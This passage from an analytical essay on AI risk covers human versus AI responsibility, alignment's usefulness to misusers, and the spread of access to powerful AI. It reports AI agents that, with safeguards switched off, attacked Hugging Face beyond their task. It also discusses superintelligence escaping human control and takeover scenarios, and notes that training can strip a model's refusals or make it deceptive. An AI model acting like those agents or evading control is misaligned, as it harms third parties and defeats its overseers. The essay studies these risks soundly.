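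The premise that people can minimise the risk by minimising frailty assumes that they can reduce frailty enough. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they can, and point out that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence, ordinary mistakes may be enough to cause disaster.

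Even if better human conduct were enough, people would have to know what to change. Giving a model a faulty training score is a human mistake, but avoiding it requires research into what models learn from scores. So work on human failings can't simply replace work on how AI behaves.

The blunter version, that people are the problem and therefore AI is not, holds only if a disaster has a single cause. When a smoker falls asleep and sets his mattress on fire, he is at fault, but a mattress that didn't burn would have saved him. Likewise, if a reckless company released a misaligned AI that caused a disaster, the company would be at fault, but the AI would still be dangerous. Either a more careful company or a safer AI would have prevented the disaster.

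Swoboda and colleagues still think the argument contains an important truth, because reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks. That is a good reason to regulate companies, but it doesn't show that the takeover argument is wrong.

### Who is responsible for what an AI does?

Critics also object that describing AI as an agent hides the choices of the companies that make it. Ed Zitron made this objection about the Hugging Face attack, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has said that people who invest heavily in AI use talk of an existential threat as a diversion.

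In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Someone who blamed only the vision system would have tried to improve it and left the pressure on the engineers in place.

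The Hugging Face attack is different because the agents made some of the important decisions. OpenAI chose to give them impossible exercises and switch off safeguards, but nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target. "OpenAI did it" is a fair answer to who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked that company, which someone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know.

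A company can be responsible for an AI system without being able to control it. A man who lights a campfire in a dry forest is fully responsible for the fire that follows, even if he can't put it out. If he could have foreseen that he wouldn't be able to, he was wrong to light the campfire. The same is true of a company that builds an AI it has reason to think nobody can control.

Some people find human choice reassuring because there will be many chances to stop. Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an unstoppable malevolent computer is not to build one. Others expect that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off, but he has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

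Swoboda and colleagues distinguish choices that people make before superintelligence exists from choices they hope to make afterwards. They agree that the earlier choices are real opportunities, but think that anyone relying on the later ones underestimates an opponent that could earn money, manipulate people and find resources without human help. Their reply may go too far, since even a superintelligence might have to wait years for factories that run without people. But it shows that Pinker's advice and the takeover argument are compatible, because being unable to stop a superintelligence once it existed would be a strong reason not to build one.

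### Alignment can help the wrong user

Whether the danger comes from the AI or its user matters in practice because reducing one danger can increase the other. Alignment, the obvious answer to the takeover argument, can also help a dictator if it makes the AI obedient, because he can't carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing something else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this conflict for AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work.

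They don't think the conflict is inevitable, because it depends on whose goals the AI shares. An AI aligned only with its owner may ignore everyone else's interests, but one that gives weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally leaves no one out. Partial alignment could also help if it made an AI safe enough not to take over but too disobedient for a dictator to use. Or it could combine both dangers, producing an AI obedient enough to help with one terrible attack but still likely to turn on its owner later.

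The methods that make AI aligned also tend to make it useful to whoever controls it. To make a model helpful, honest and harmless, companies commonly have people compare its answers, then train it to give the kind they prefer. A helpful, honest model is as useful to a poisoner as to a chemist, so to be harmless it must also be trained to refuse the poisoner. But a small amount of further training can remove those refusals. Another method changes a model's internal activity directly, and it can be used to make the model either more honest or more deceptive.

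Developers can also align an AI either to a person's goals as they change or to the goals the person has now. Suppose a company gives its AI a permanent copy of its present, decent goals. If the company's leaders later decide to become dictators, the AI won't help them, but if the original goals contained a mistake, the leaders may be unable to correct it. An AI that follows their changing goals lets them correct mistakes, but it also lets them turn it against everyone else. Safety researchers want AI that people can correct, but this also allows a thief who steals the system to change its goals.

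An AI that firmly refused to help with atrocities would avoid much of this problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that a superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. But it would have to judge which orders were misuse, and if it judged badly, it might resist people who were entitled to change it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less conflict in robustness research, which is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile messages. Such research could make refusals harder to get around without making the model more obedient.

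This doesn't show that alignment research is a mistake, because it could still lower the total risk. If it cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 5 per cent but raised the chance of a catastrophe caused by people from 2 to 10 per cent, the total would fall from 22 to 15 per cent, assuming the two risks don't overlap. If the second risk rose to 20 per cent, the total would rise to 25. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusions are speculative and cover only a few techniques. Their best-supported point is that people planning a catastrophe with AI usually need one that will carry out the plan reliably, so making AI reliable removes an obstacle for them.

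### Spreading access or restricting it

Decisions about who can use powerful AI involve a similar conflict. Keeping it from terrorists tends to leave it with a few people who might seize power. If a model is released openly, anyone who downloads it may misuse it, or make it misaligned by retraining it. But open release also helps independent researchers study the model's faults and makes it harder for one group to have far better AI than everyone else.

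Adding power grabs to the earlier example of 1,000 users, who each had a 0.01 per cent chance per year of causing mass death, shows how the two dangers can combine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single holder of a powerful AI would have a 5 per cent chance per year of seizing power permanently, and that rivals get in one another's way, so that with *n* holders the total chance of a successful seizure is 5/*n* per cent. The yearly risk, in per cent, is then roughly:

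0.01 × *n* + 5/*n*

With one holder, the risk is about 5 per cent, almost all of it from a seizure of power. With a thousand, it is about 10 per cent, almost all of it from mass death. The risk is lowest, at roughly 0.45 per cent, with about 22 holders. The example shows that both monopoly and general release can be much worse than an intermediate number of holders, though the exact number is not meaningful.

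Real holders differ, so it also matters who they are. Twenty hospitals are safer than twenty militias, and twenty companies under one president's control may not restrain him at all. Rivals might also form an alliance, or race one another and neglect safety. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider neither concentration nor wide access automatically safe. They ask whether other people can challenge the holders' decisions and hold them to account.

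Ngo worries that people who fear small groups and people who fear large ones will split into opposing camps, but both could support some of the same policies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess powerful systems before release, and making companies liable for harm. An assessor with enough access could look for an AI's hidden goals as well as for a hidden loyalty to the company's owner, and a slower race would leave more time to find either. But the assessors would have to be independent of both the company and the government, since either might be planning a coup.
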